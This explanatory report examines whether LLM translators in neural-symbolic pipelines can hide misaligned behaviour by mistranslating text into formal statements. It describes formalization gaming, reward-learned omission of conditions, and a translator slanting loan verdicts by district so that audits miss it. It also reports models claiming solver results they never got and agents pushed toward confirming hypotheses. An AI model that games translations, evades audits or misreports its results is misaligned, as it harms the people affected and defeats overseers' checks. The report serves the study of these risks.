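# Can hybrid neural-symbolic pipelines hide misaligned behaviour in the translation step?

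## What is a neural-symbolic pipeline, and where does translation happen in it?

A neural-symbolic pipeline is a computer system with two parts. A neural model, now usually a large language model (LLM) like those behind chatbots, reads ordinary text or raw data and writes formulas, rules or code. A second program, the solver, then derives answers from that output by following fixed rules. Language models can interpret loosely worded text but make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, so the pipeline leaves that reasoning to the solver, which is reliable but can't process ordinary English. Engineers use such pipelines to solve logic problems, check a chatbot's answers against company policy, verify software and prove theorems.

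In the translation step, or formalization, the neural model acts as the translator and turns language into symbols. Its output, the formal statement, contains the facts, the rules and the question to settle. The solver's guarantee covers only the reasoning from the formal statement onward, so if that statement misrepresents the text, the solver will reason correctly about the wrong problem.

### One text through every stage

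*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to follow in full. The premises are that when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The question is whether Harry gains knowledge.

The translator begins by choosing predicates, which are names for properties and relations: Person, Book, Reads, Gains. It then writes the premises as axioms, meaning formulas that the solver takes as given and never questions. A full set looks like this:

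```
for every x and y: if Person(x), Book(y) and Reads(x, y), then Gains(x, Knowledge)
Reads(Harry, Walden)
Person(Harry)
Book(Walden)
```

The query is Gains(Harry, Knowledge). LINC passes the premises and the query to Prover9, an automated theorem prover, which can assume the opposite of the query and look for a contradiction. With Harry as x and Walden as y, the last three lines meet the condition of the first, so Harry gains knowledge. This contradicts the assumption, so the verdict is True. The verdict would be False if the negation of the query followed instead, and Uncertain if neither followed. In the last stage, narration, a model or a simple rule turns the verdict back into ordinary language, such as "Yes, Harry gains knowledge."

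Olausson and colleagues chose this case because it went wrong. The translator left out Person(Harry), a fact too obvious to state in English. The formulas printed in the paper also lack Book(Walden), which is in the English text. Prover9 correctly returned Uncertain, since nothing in the formal statement made Harry a person.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, write the whole sequence as a chain:

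q —F→ φ —(D, cert)→ (v, c) —χ→ v —N→ a

Formalization F turns a query q into a formula φ. The solver D decides φ and returns a verdict v with a certificate c. A checker χ examines the certificate, and narration N produces the answer a. An LLM performs F and N, so the same query can yield different formulas on different runs. D and χ are ordinary deterministic programs.

A certificate is a record that lets a separate program confirm the solver's verdict without trusting the solver. For example, one small query from Huang and Deng asks whether the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y" is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for x and y makes it true. The last two parts force both variables to be false, which makes the first part false, so the verdict is "unsatisfiable". The certificate could be that derivation, or a list of all four combinations with the part that each one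 breaks. In their experiments, Huang and Deng did the equivalent for formulas of eight and ten variables, which have 256 and 1,024 combinations. The certificate for a satisfiable formula is simpler, because it only has to give one assignment that works.

All of this concerns φ. The certificate doesn't refer to q or a, and because it doesn't cover a, Huang and Deng could get models to narrate the opposite of a correct verdict.

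### Solvers and proof assistants

A SAT solver handles formulas built from true-or-false variables, while an SMT solver such as Microsoft's Z3 also handles arithmetic, arrays and strings. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates SMT solving with the constraints x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 and the query x − 2. Z3 finds x = 2 and y = 1 and returns 0. Z3 can also report that constraints contradict one another, and the pipeline can detect that they allow several answers. These checks sometimes reveal a translator's mistake, but they don't catch constraints that are consistent and have only one answer but describe the wrong problem.

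With a proof assistant, by contrast, a person or model writes the proof and the program checks it. The best known is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for exact definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small trusted component, has to check every proof before Lean accepts it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) draws a "trust boundary" around the kernel. In that paper's account, the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, and everything before and after that check needs some other kind of assurance.

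### From semantic parsing to one-pass proofs

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to turn sentences into logic back to the language programs of the 1960s and 1970s. That work led to semantic parsing, which *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (Kamath and Das, 2018) defines as converting natural language into logical forms that a machine can execute. According to *Toward Code Generation* (2021), the early systems used hand-written patterns that were brittle and confined to one domain. From the late 1990s, researchers had programs learn the rules from examples, and neural parsers followed. In 2018, a group working with proof assistants introduced the word "autoformalization" for the mathematical branch of the same task.

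In 2023 three systems replaced the specialised parser with a general LLM given only a few worked examples in its prompt. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) split the job into problem formulation, symbolic reasoning and result interpretation, and paired each type of problem with its own solver. When the solver could not run a formula, Logic-LM sent the error message back to the model for another try. On five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM beat the same LLMs answering directly by 39.2% on average, and beat chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, by 18.4%. However, the retry loop misses formulas that run but mean the wrong thing, because they produce no error message.

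In SatLM, from the same month, the LLM only stated the problem's constraints, and Z3 worked out the solution. LINC, published in October, sampled ten translations of each problem and took a majority vote over the resulting verdicts. With GPT-4 as translator, it reached 98.3% on ProofWriter, a set of short machine-generated sentences. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in natural English, it scored 72.5% against 75.3% for GPT-4 reasoning alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Olausson and colleagues suggest that ProofWriter's sentences may be easier to translate into logic. If so, translation was the weakest step in the pipeline once the solver took over the deduction.

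Pan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, promising faithful reasoning provided that the formulation is correct. So do Ye and colleagues, who promise a correct answer "with respect to the parsed specification". But as Huang and Deng point out, the evaluations of all three systems measured only whether the final answers were correct.

These designs separated translation from derivation partly because earlier models usually failed when they did both at once. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, cite success rates of 10–15% for GPT-4-era models that wrote the formal statement and its proof together. In their own tests, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did both in a single pass, and 87–99% of the resulting Lean files compiled. Combining the steps gives the model an incentive to choose axioms that make the proof easier, because it now has to finish the proof itself.

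By September 2026, nobody needed to write Lean code by hand any more, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers together that autumn, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counted around 45% that came with some Lean code. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean followed in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so the proof's author didn't have to translate it. Most text that people would like to run through a solver doesn't already have a vetted formal version.

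### Valid and faithful

Kim and colleagues call the two properties validity and faithfulness, and neither implies the other. A proof is valid if Lean's kernel accepts it, and a formal statement is faithful if its axioms keep the meaning of the original premises.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that compares chatbot answers with a customer's written rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a parental-leave policy under which full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible. Here are two candidate translations of that rule.

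```
if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave
eligibleForParentalLeave
```

The upper line is a faithful if-then rule. The lower one asserts eligibility outright, and AWS gives it as an example of what not to write. Suppose a full-time employee with three months of service asks whether they are eligible for leave, and the chatbot says yes. The solver reasons correctly from either line, but with the if-then rule it returns SATISFIABLE, AWS's label for a claim that the rules neither prove nor refute, and with the bare assertion it returns VALID.

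For an employee with 18 months of service, however, both lines lead to VALID, so whether the bare assertion counts as faithful depends on the definition. Huang and Deng count a formalization as faithful when D(φ) = D(φ*), meaning that it produces the same verdict as φ*, the formula the user intended. By that test, the bare assertion is faithful for the long-serving employee and unfaithful for the newcomer. Kim and colleagues define faithfulness by meaning, so the bare assertion is unfaithful for everyone. Their stricter definition is safer for any formal statement used for more than one question, such as a leave policy, because a tester who happens to try only long-serving employees will not notice the error. Mensfelt and colleagues make the same criticism of scoring translations by their final answers.

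They also doubt that anyone could completely automate the stricter test. They argue that a fully formal proof that a formula matches a sentence appears impossible even in principle, because the sentence's intended meaning was never formal, so some person or model has to judge the match. In its documentation, AWS describes the solver step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation "may contain errors". Omission is a particular risk. In AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late, and the claim can pass as VALID if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

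### Three kinds of unfaithful translation

The simplest kind of mistranslation is an error that benefits no one. For example, an employee writes that she has worked somewhere for two years. The policy counts months, but the translator, working from a vague description of the variable, enters 2 instead of 24.

Rewards can also teach a model to distort its translations. Suppose a developer trains a translator and rewards it whenever the solver finds a proof. Leaving out a condition that makes the proof harder will earn more reward than translating faithfully, so training will give the model a lasting tendency to leave such conditions out, even if it never plans to.

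A mistranslation is deliberate only if the model has a goal of its own, can tell that a faithful formula would stand in its way, and writes a different formula for that reason. This could happen if an AI agent translates the security rules that a solver then applies to the agent's own access requests.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes only one distinction here, between mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without knowing it, and misalignment, where it knowingly goes against its developer's intent. But the paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned, which would put many distortions learned from rewards in the same category as deliberate ones. A finer division is useful for translators because the remedies differ. Ordinary testing deals well with errors, and a better reward may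 correct a bias that came from a bad one, but a model that distorts on purpose might behave well whenever it detects a test.

All three can produce the same formula, so a reader can't tell from the formula alone why a condition is missing. Kim and colleagues therefore define "formalization gaming" by its outcome alone, as unfaithfulness that lets a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed. They attribute no intent to the model.

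### What hiding would require

For a translation step to hide misaligned behaviour, three things have to hold together.

The translation must change the outcome, which in Huang and Deng's notation means that D(φ) differs from D(φ*). An odd choice of predicate is harmless if it changes no verdict.

The changes must also run consistently in a direction the user did not want. Consistency alone proves little, because honest errors can lean one way too. When LINC's translators left out background facts, verdicts shifted towards Uncertain. Olausson and colleagues found that LINC missed more true and false conclusions than chain-of-thought did, but was more often right when it answered True or False. That shift benefits nobody, whereas a shift towards approving the translator's own requests would benefit the translator. Even then, the pattern could come from a badly chosen reward, so meeting this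 condition establishes misaligned behaviour but not intent. A model that distorted one formula in ten thousand, only when it mattered, would leave too few cases to reveal a pattern.

Finally, the translation must pass the pipeline's checks, which vary in strictness. Logic-LM accepts any formula that runs, so almost any distortion in correct syntax would pass. AWS has several LLMs translate the same input independently and measures how many of them agree on the meaning, so a distortion peculiar to one model would show up as disagreement, but one shared by the models would not.

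## How much can a translator change the outcome without breaking a rule?

A translator can reverse a verdict without writing an unfaithful formula. Rules in ordinary language nearly always allow more than one reading. The translator has to choose one before the solver can start, and the solver will accept any reading written in correct syntax.

### What a proof guarantees

Suppose a solver derives an answer Q from axioms A₁ to Aₙ. If the solver is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true formulas to a false one, then Q holds in every situation where all the axioms hold. In classical logic, that amounts to proving one long conditional:

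(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → Q

The solver proves only this conditional. To conclude Q, someone also has to establish that the axioms are true, which the solver can't do because it has no access to the file, statute or dataset they came from. It treats an axiom that a lawyer spent a week checking the same as one the translator made up. If an axiom is false, the proof of the conditional is still valid, but Q could be true or false. The translator writes all the axioms and Q.

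An invented lending rule gives an idea of how much room this leaves. To get a loan, an applicant needs "income above 30,000 or a guarantor, and no recent default". (A guarantor is someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't.) The applicant has a salary of 28,000, freelance income of 4,000, no guarantor, and one missed payment 26 months ago. Here is one possible formal statement:

```
Approve if and only if (Income > 30000 or Guarantor) and not RecentDefault
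Income = 28000
not Guarantor
not RecentDefault
query: Approve
```

The solver proves from these lines that the answer is no. The formal statement omits both the freelance income and the missed payment, so someone who reads only that statement cannot tell that the translator had anything to decide.

### What the translator has to settle

The fact "income = 28000" depends on the translator's decision about what counts as income, even though the number looks copied from the file. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines a similar step in research, where a language model turns text into labels and a statistical test then runs on the labels. Small changes to the prompt or the model's settings can change the scientific conclusion. The paper calls a wrong conclusion "feasible" if at least one configuration produces it. A translator doesn't need to search for such a configuration, because it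 can choose the label directly.

The translator can also change the outcome through its choice of predicates. If it defines one predicate, Default, for everything from a late instalment to an unpaid loan, no later rule can treat the late instalment more leniently, because the vocabulary has no separate term for it.

Thresholds are easier to spot. "Recent" needs a number of months, and the bank's rule doesn't have one.

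Quantifiers, the "for every" and "for some" of logic, matter when there is more than one of something. If the file covers three tax years, "income above 30,000" could mean in every year or in at least one, and a freelancer with uneven earnings may pass the second test but fail the first. The way conditions are grouped can also change the outcome. The comma in the bank's rule suggests that the default condition applies to everybody. Without the comma, a translator could apply the condition to guarantors only, and anyone earning above 30,000 would get a loan whatever their record.

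Files also have gaps. Under a closed-world assumption, common in databases and in logic-programming languages such as Prolog, anything the system can't prove counts as false. Under an open-world assumption, it stays unknown. If a file doesn't mention loan defaults, the closed-world reading gives the applicant a clean record, while the open-world reading leaves approval unproved. If the file doesn't mention a guarantor, the closed-world reading hurts the applicant, because it assumes there is none. In LINC's example about Harry and *Walden*, the solver returned Uncertain because the fact Person(Harry) was missing, whereas a closed-world solver would have returned False. A translator that can add default assumptions one predicate at a time can therefore choose which applicants are hurt by missing information.

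Finally, the choice of query determines who bears the burden of proof. A pipeline can refuse a loan unless the solver proves approval, or approve it unless the solver proves refusal. The two rules give the same result when the file is complete. When the file has a gap that matters, the solver can prove neither, so the first rule refuses the loan and the second grants it. The words "if and only if" in the formal statement above are also a choice of this kind, because with a plain "if" the solver could never prove a refusal.

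### When the axioms contradict one another

A translator that writes contradictory axioms has no limits left. Suppose it copies "no defaults" from the application form, where the applicant ticked a box, and also enters a recent default from the credit record. The solver can now reason like this:

1. RecentDefault (from the credit record).
2. RecentDefault or Approve (from line 1, because an "or" is true when either side is).
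3. not RecentDefault (from the form).
4. Approve (from lines 2 and 3).

These steps don't depend on what "Approve" means. The same four lines would prove "not Approve" or "the bank owes the applicant a million" if either replaced it. The conditional guarantee still holds in every case, but it is empty because no situation makes all the axioms true.

Contradictory axioms are the easiest abuse to catch. A pipeline can use the solver to search for a contradiction in the axioms alone, or for proofs of both the query and its negation, and reject the formal statement if it finds the contradiction or both proofs. But no procedure can confirm consistency in every case for first-order logic, the kind with "for every" and "for some", so a search that reaches its time limit without finding a contradiction doesn't show that the axioms are consistent.

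Legal rules often conflict, and some people who encode law use a logic designed to handle this. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes defeasible deontic logic, in which two rules with opposite conclusions cancel out unless the coder ranks one above the other. In its example from Australian copyright law, one rule forbids anyone but the owner to reproduce a literary work, and another permits fair dealing for research. When a researcher makes a copy, the logic gives no answer until someone writes that the research rule wins. This approach prevents a contradiction from proving everything, but the translator has to write the ranking as well as the rules.

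### Eight translations of one application

In the loan example, even with a complete file and consistent axioms, the translator must decide whether freelance income counts, whether "recent" means 24 or 36 months, and whether one missed payment is a default. Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible translations.

| | Freelance income counts? | "Recent" means | Missed payment is a default? | Verdict |
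|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 24 months | Yes | Approve |
| 2 | Yes | 24 months | No | Approve |
| 3 | Yes | 36 months | Yes | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | 36 months | No | Approve |
| 5 | No | 24 months | Yes | Refuse |
| 6 | No | 24 months | No | Refuse |
| 7 | No | 36 months | Yes | Refuse |
| 8 | No | 36 months | No | Refuse |

Three of the eight rows end in approval and five in refusal, and the solver can supply a valid proof for each. The freelance income matters most. If the translator leaves it out, the result is refusal whatever the other two readings are, because 28,000 is below the line and there is no guarantor. Approval requires counting the freelance income and making at least one of the other two readings lenient.

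It is hard to call any of the eight translations unfaithful, because Huang and Deng's test for faithfulness compares a formula with the one the user intended, and this bank never decided what it intended. Formalization gaming, as Kim and colleagues define it, requires an unfaithful translation, but here a translator can get either verdict without one. This difficulty is inherent in formalizing law. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes every encoding of a statute as an interpretation. Only the courts can provide an authoritative one, and only for provisions that come up in a dispute.

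If the translator used the same row for everybody, the bank would at least have a consistent policy, though it might dislike the row. A translator that picks a row for each file can treat identical files differently. Suppose 200 applicants have this same file, 100 from each of two districts. Any fixed row approves all of them or none. A translator that picks rows at random approves about 75, split roughly evenly between the districts. If it instead counts freelance income only for the first district and chooses the other two readings at random, it approves about 75 applicants from the first district and none from the second.

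The total is the same in the last two cases, so a manager who watches the overall approval rate will see no difference. An auditor who opens single files won't see one either, because each file has a defensible reading and a valid proof. The slant appears only when someone compares the translations of similar files, and they then need statistics to tell it from chance. Real files also differ in many small ways, so the translator can justify every difference in treatment.

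### How far do defensible choices move real results?

The loan file is deliberately borderline. If most cases were clear-cut, the translator's freedom would matter little. Statistics offers some evidence on how much it matters, because a data analyst's job is much like the translator's. The analyst turns a question into a statistical model, and software then correctly computes the answer for whatever model it receives.

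In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates, reported as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

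The highest estimate, 2.93, had a margin of uncertainty from 0.11 to 78.66, and only one other estimate exceeded 1.71. The split over significance barely depends on these two outliers, and it came from ordinary decisions. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other influences that an analysis allows for. Ten teams controlled for a player's club or league, and one team leader's reanalysis suggested that this could explain why some of them found no significant effect. Whether to control for club or league is the same sort of decision as whether to count freelance income.

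The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and the ratings they gave one another's work each explained little of the variation. So honest experts can reach very different results, which makes a dishonest expert hard to detect.

Experiments with legal rules come closer to the translation step. Robohub reported on one in which researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, and even this simple rule required decisions that nobody had expected. Escher found considerable variation in how legal experts and programmers encode the same statute in *Cod(e)ifying The Law*. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* uses as its baseline an earlier study in which three experienced coders separately translated sections of the Australian Copyright Act. On average, they shared about 4% of their terms and none of their rules. After the researchers matched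 names that meant the same thing, the coders shared 40% of their terms and 17% of their rules.

Those percentages measure differences in wording and structure, so they overstate differences in outcome. "If A or B, then C" has the same consequences as the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", yet they count as a disagreement when the texts are compared. The football study, by contrast, measured results directly, but its question was loose enough for teams to answer different versions of it.

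### AI analysts under different instructions

Language models now do this kind of analysis cheaply, and researchers can run thousands of analyses with one instruction changed. Some of the variation in the results would occur even without that change. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that the output differed between runs with identical settings.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets: the football records, a trial of AI coding assistants, and US election surveys. They specified which quantity to estimate, so the AI analysts couldn't disagree because they measured different things. Four models worked under five instructions. The first called the hypothesis implausible, the second was neutral, the third called it plausible, the fourth asked the analyst to look for supporting analyses within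 normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to keep trying until an analysis supported the hypothesis. From the first instruction to the last, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the election data and by 66 on the coding trial.

One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited every run, using a separate auditor's prompt. It rejected about a fifth of the runs under the first three instructions and more than half under the two that asked for confirmation. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

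Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, produced a much larger effect by changing only what AI agents believed. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs in a short paragraph and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, but told none of them to reach a particular result. They assigned 20 agents to each belief on each of four questions, including whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups still reached opposing conclusions after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes, although the gap was smaller.

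According to their notes, two agents responded differently to nearly identical negative estimates, and a competent statistician might have responded either way. The one with anti-immigration beliefs took the result as evidence. Its counterpart decided that differences between countries were probably distorting the figures, and added controls.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. Pass rates didn't differ significantly between the camps. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, about as much as a published paper would contain, but not the other 99 models. Similarly, a bank officer who sees one row of the loan table doesn't see the other rows.

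A third experiment points the other way. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also used the immigration question, and ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under every condition. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy changed their methods but not their average estimates, and their verdicts changed no more than chance would explain. When explicitly instructed to select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, though its estimates hardly changed. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3.

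The two teams may disagree about the effect of belief because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run. Miao and colleagues looked at the single analysis the agent chose to report, and found that this choice widened the gap in every domain. The teams also used different models and prompts. The three experiments give fairly strong evidence that an instruction to find support can shift some models' results a long way through defensible choices, but much weaker evidence that a belief alone will.

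They also suggest that a translator would have the most scope when it can see the results of its choices. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the two camps' results were almost identical in the first round and diverged as the agents saw what each choice produced. A translator gets similar feedback if it can call the solver, look at the answer and revise, but not if it writes one formal statement and never sees the verdict. For a rule as short as the bank's, a capable model needs no feedback, because it can work out all eight verdicts before writing anything.

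### What formulas and a fixed vocabulary take away

There is a good case that formalization reduces this problem. A loan officer who doesn't count freelance work can write "insufficient income" without recording that choice. A translator who has to write a formula may leave a record of such a choice, which a reader can then object to. In the work on *Catala* (2021), a programming language for law, lawyers and programmers went through legal texts together. They came to understand better what the legislators had meant, and they found a bug in the official program that calculates French family benefits.

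The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues also supports this case. Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving out any rule for deciding what counts as support. Twelve of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended in support. A solver would have prevented this, because it can't return a verdict without a criterion. The model would have had to write one down, and somebody could then have seen that it was too generous.

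However, the trace reveals the translator's choices only if the vocabulary is detailed enough to record them. "Income = Salary + Freelance" shows that freelance income was counted, which "Income = 28000" would hide. It therefore helps to fix the vocabulary and the rules before any case arrives, as AWS's customers do when they set up a policy. If the bank writes down that freelance income counts, that recent means 36 months and that a missed payment is a default, only row 3 of the table remains possible. Our applicant is refused, but so is everyone else with the same file. A rule could still be slanted, especially if a model drafts it, and excluding freelance income would hurt self-employed applicants generally. But the same rule would apply to everyone, and a person would need to read it only once.

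A shared word list helps human coders agree, but detailed supervision seems to help more. In the second week of the copyright experiment, the three coders first agreed on a set of shared terms. Their agreement on terms, after matching names, rose from 40% to 85%, while agreement on rules rose only from 17% to 39%. They translated different sections in the two weeks, so part of the change may come from the text. In the newer experiment, two groups of four law students followed a detailed method for encoding the Act. With training and monitoring, they agreed on 87% of rules before any matching of names, but on only 18% when they worked on other sections alone.

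A full specification can also make AI analysts' estimates vary much less. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the documented method of one human team from the football study, the estimates clustered around that team's original result, and the remaining undocumented decisions didn't change the conclusion. Specifying only the exact quantity to estimate is less effective. When Miao and colleagues tried this, similar gaps between the camps remained.

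Even careful preparation leaves the translator some choices. Some remain because nobody listed them. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytical decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work didn't fit the categories they had drawn up, and in one example such a decision shifted the conclusion. Other choices remain because the people who wrote the rule wanted them to. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as examples of words that are deliberately hard to formalize, so that judges can consider context. A vocabulary can include a predicate called Reasonable, but someone still has to decide in each case whether it is true.

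The hardest choice to eliminate is how to match the facts to the vocabulary. Even with row 3 fixed, the translator has to decide whether a payment of 4,000 from a former client is freelance income or a refund of expenses, and whether an instalment that arrived nine days late was "missed". It also has to decide what to enter when the file lacks the information, unless the bank has fixed a default for that too. If the translator records the instalment as late but not missed, the applicant gets the loan under the bank's rule as written.

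## How often do models mistranslate when nothing is at stake?

A deliberate mistranslation can pass as a mistake only where mistakes are common, and how common they are depends heavily on the text. In 2026 tests that gave models no reason to prefer one answer to another, the best model got about 95% of law-school logic puzzles right with a solver's help, but only 78% of program specifications and 75% of contract clauses.

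### Eight ways to get a sentence wrong

Logic teachers catalogued these mistakes long before language models made them. *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic* (Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues, 2008) classifies the errors in a very large set of student translations. *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2024) sorts the errors of language models in a similar way. Kim and colleagues combined the two into a list of eight kinds of mistranslation, shown here with examples from an imaginary office.

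| Mistake in | Sentence | Wrong formula | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | Every manager can approve leave. | for every x: Manager(x) and CanApprove(x) | Everyone is a manager and can approve leave. |
| Negation | Contractors get no leave. | for every x: if Contractor(x), then GetsLeave(x) | Contractors get leave. |
| Quantifier | Every manager can approve leave. | for some x: if Manager(x), then CanApprove(x) | Almost nothing (see below). |
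| Direction | Every manager can approve leave. | for every x: if CanApprove(x), then Manager(x) | Only managers can approve leave. |
| Scope | If any manager objects, the request fails. | if (for every manager x: Objects(x)), then Fails | The request fails if all the managers object. |
| Predicate | Anna requested leave. | TookLeave(Anna) | Anna took leave. |
| Entity | Anna requested leave. | RequestedLeave(Ben) | Ben requested leave. |
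| Argument order | Anna manages Ben. | Manages(Ben, Anna) | Ben manages Anna. |

Kim and colleagues trace the quantifier mistake to the 2024 study and the other seven to the 2008 one. They added three more types of mistake (omitted, invented and contradictory axioms) because the earlier studies looked at one sentence at a time, whereas a pipeline translates several together.

Every wrong formula in the table has correct syntax, so a solver will run it without an error message. Thatikonda and colleagues give the example of "All men are mortal" translated as "for some x: if Man(x), then Mortal(x)". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, so this formula is true if there is anything that isn't a man, such as a chair. A solver can't use it to prove that Socrates is mortal.

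Students make these mistakes fairly often. In *Using edit distance to analyse errors in a natural language to logic translation corpus*, Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox counted 286,000 errors in 2.3 million translations, or about 12%. The exercises used propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, so the figure probably understates how often people would make mistakes with the richer logic in the table.

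Models can also translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate first and prove afterwards, the final answer was the same in all three runs for only 61–72% of problems, compared with 82–94% when the models did both steps at once. Kim and colleagues blame the translations for the difference. In one case, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a "for some" formula in one run and a "for every" formula in another.

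### What contracts leave unsaid

Contracts are usually longer and less explicit than exercise sentences. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a claim. The models had to decide whether each clause entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

The clauses came from ContractNLI, a public dataset whose labels reflect ordinary legal interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample of clause-claim pairs by a stricter standard, under which a clause entails a claim only if the clause can't be true while the claim is false. This moved 89 pairs to neutral (71 from entailment and 18 from contradiction) and only 18 out of it. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The paired claim is that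 the recipient may not use it for any purpose the agreement doesn't state. The clause doesn't entail the claim, because the other party may have disclosed the information for a purpose that isn't in the agreement.

Wang and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, the model read the English and answered directly. In the second, it translated the clause and the claim into logic, then answered from its own formulas. In the third, the solver Z3 computed the answer from the model's formulas. The table shows the accuracy of each method and the share of pairs for which the model had not produced usable solver code after three rounds of repair.

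| Model | Direct answer | Model answers from its formulas | Z3 answers from the formulas | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%. The solver scored lower than this for two of the models and no higher for Qwen. Unusable code only partly explains these results, since Claude's code always ran eventually but still gave the wrong result for a quarter of the pairs.

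The solver answers "neutral" more often because, as in LINC's example about Harry, the formulas lack assumptions that a model fills in when it reads the English. When GPT-OSS-120B answered directly, it mistook neutral pairs for entailment in 17.4% of cases and entailment for neutral in 6.5%. With Z3, the first rate fell to 8.2% and the second rose to 18.1%. The translators were prompted to write out a contract's unstated assumptions, but they often left out ones the proof needed and sometimes added ones with no basis in the clause.

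The second method's higher scores overstate how well it works. Its prompt asked the model to run the solver, but the models often reported an answer that Z3 didn't give when Wang and colleagues ran the same code. The rate of this "scope laundering", as they call it, ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate was 28.6% when unusable code was excluded.

Not every wrong answer in the third method is a clear mistranslation either. Two annotators using the same written guidelines agreed on only 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a label should be entailment or neutral. When annotators disagree about whether an assumption is allowed, a translator that includes it hasn't clearly made an error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the lack of a clear boundary between a valid inference and an unjustified assumption.

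### Formulas that run but mean the wrong thing

Logic puzzles avoid that difficulty because they have one right answer. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 230 questions from the American law school admission test, which ask, for instance, who can sit where under a list of constraints. GPT-4o wrote one solver program per question. On the first attempt, 88% of the programs ran, but only 41% of those that ran gave the right answer.

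Sending the solver's error messages back to the model did much more to make programs run than to make them right. A model can get rid of an error message by changing what the program means. After up to two rounds of repair, 97% of programs ran and 47% of those were right. With a third round allowed, 98% ran, but the share that were right fell to 37%.

Draft-and-Prune tries to improve on this by having the model write several plans in English, each listing the people or objects in the puzzle and how to express each constraint. The model turns each plan into a program. The pipeline discards programs that allow no answer or more than one, then takes a majority vote among the rest. With 20 programs per question, GPT-4 scored 45% without discarding and 78% with it. Voting alone did little because many of the wrong programs were contradictory or too loose to single out an answer.

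The filter still passed wrong programs that gave exactly one answer. GPT-4 missed 51 questions. In 32 of them (14% of the whole test), at least one program passed the filter and the vote produced a wrong answer.

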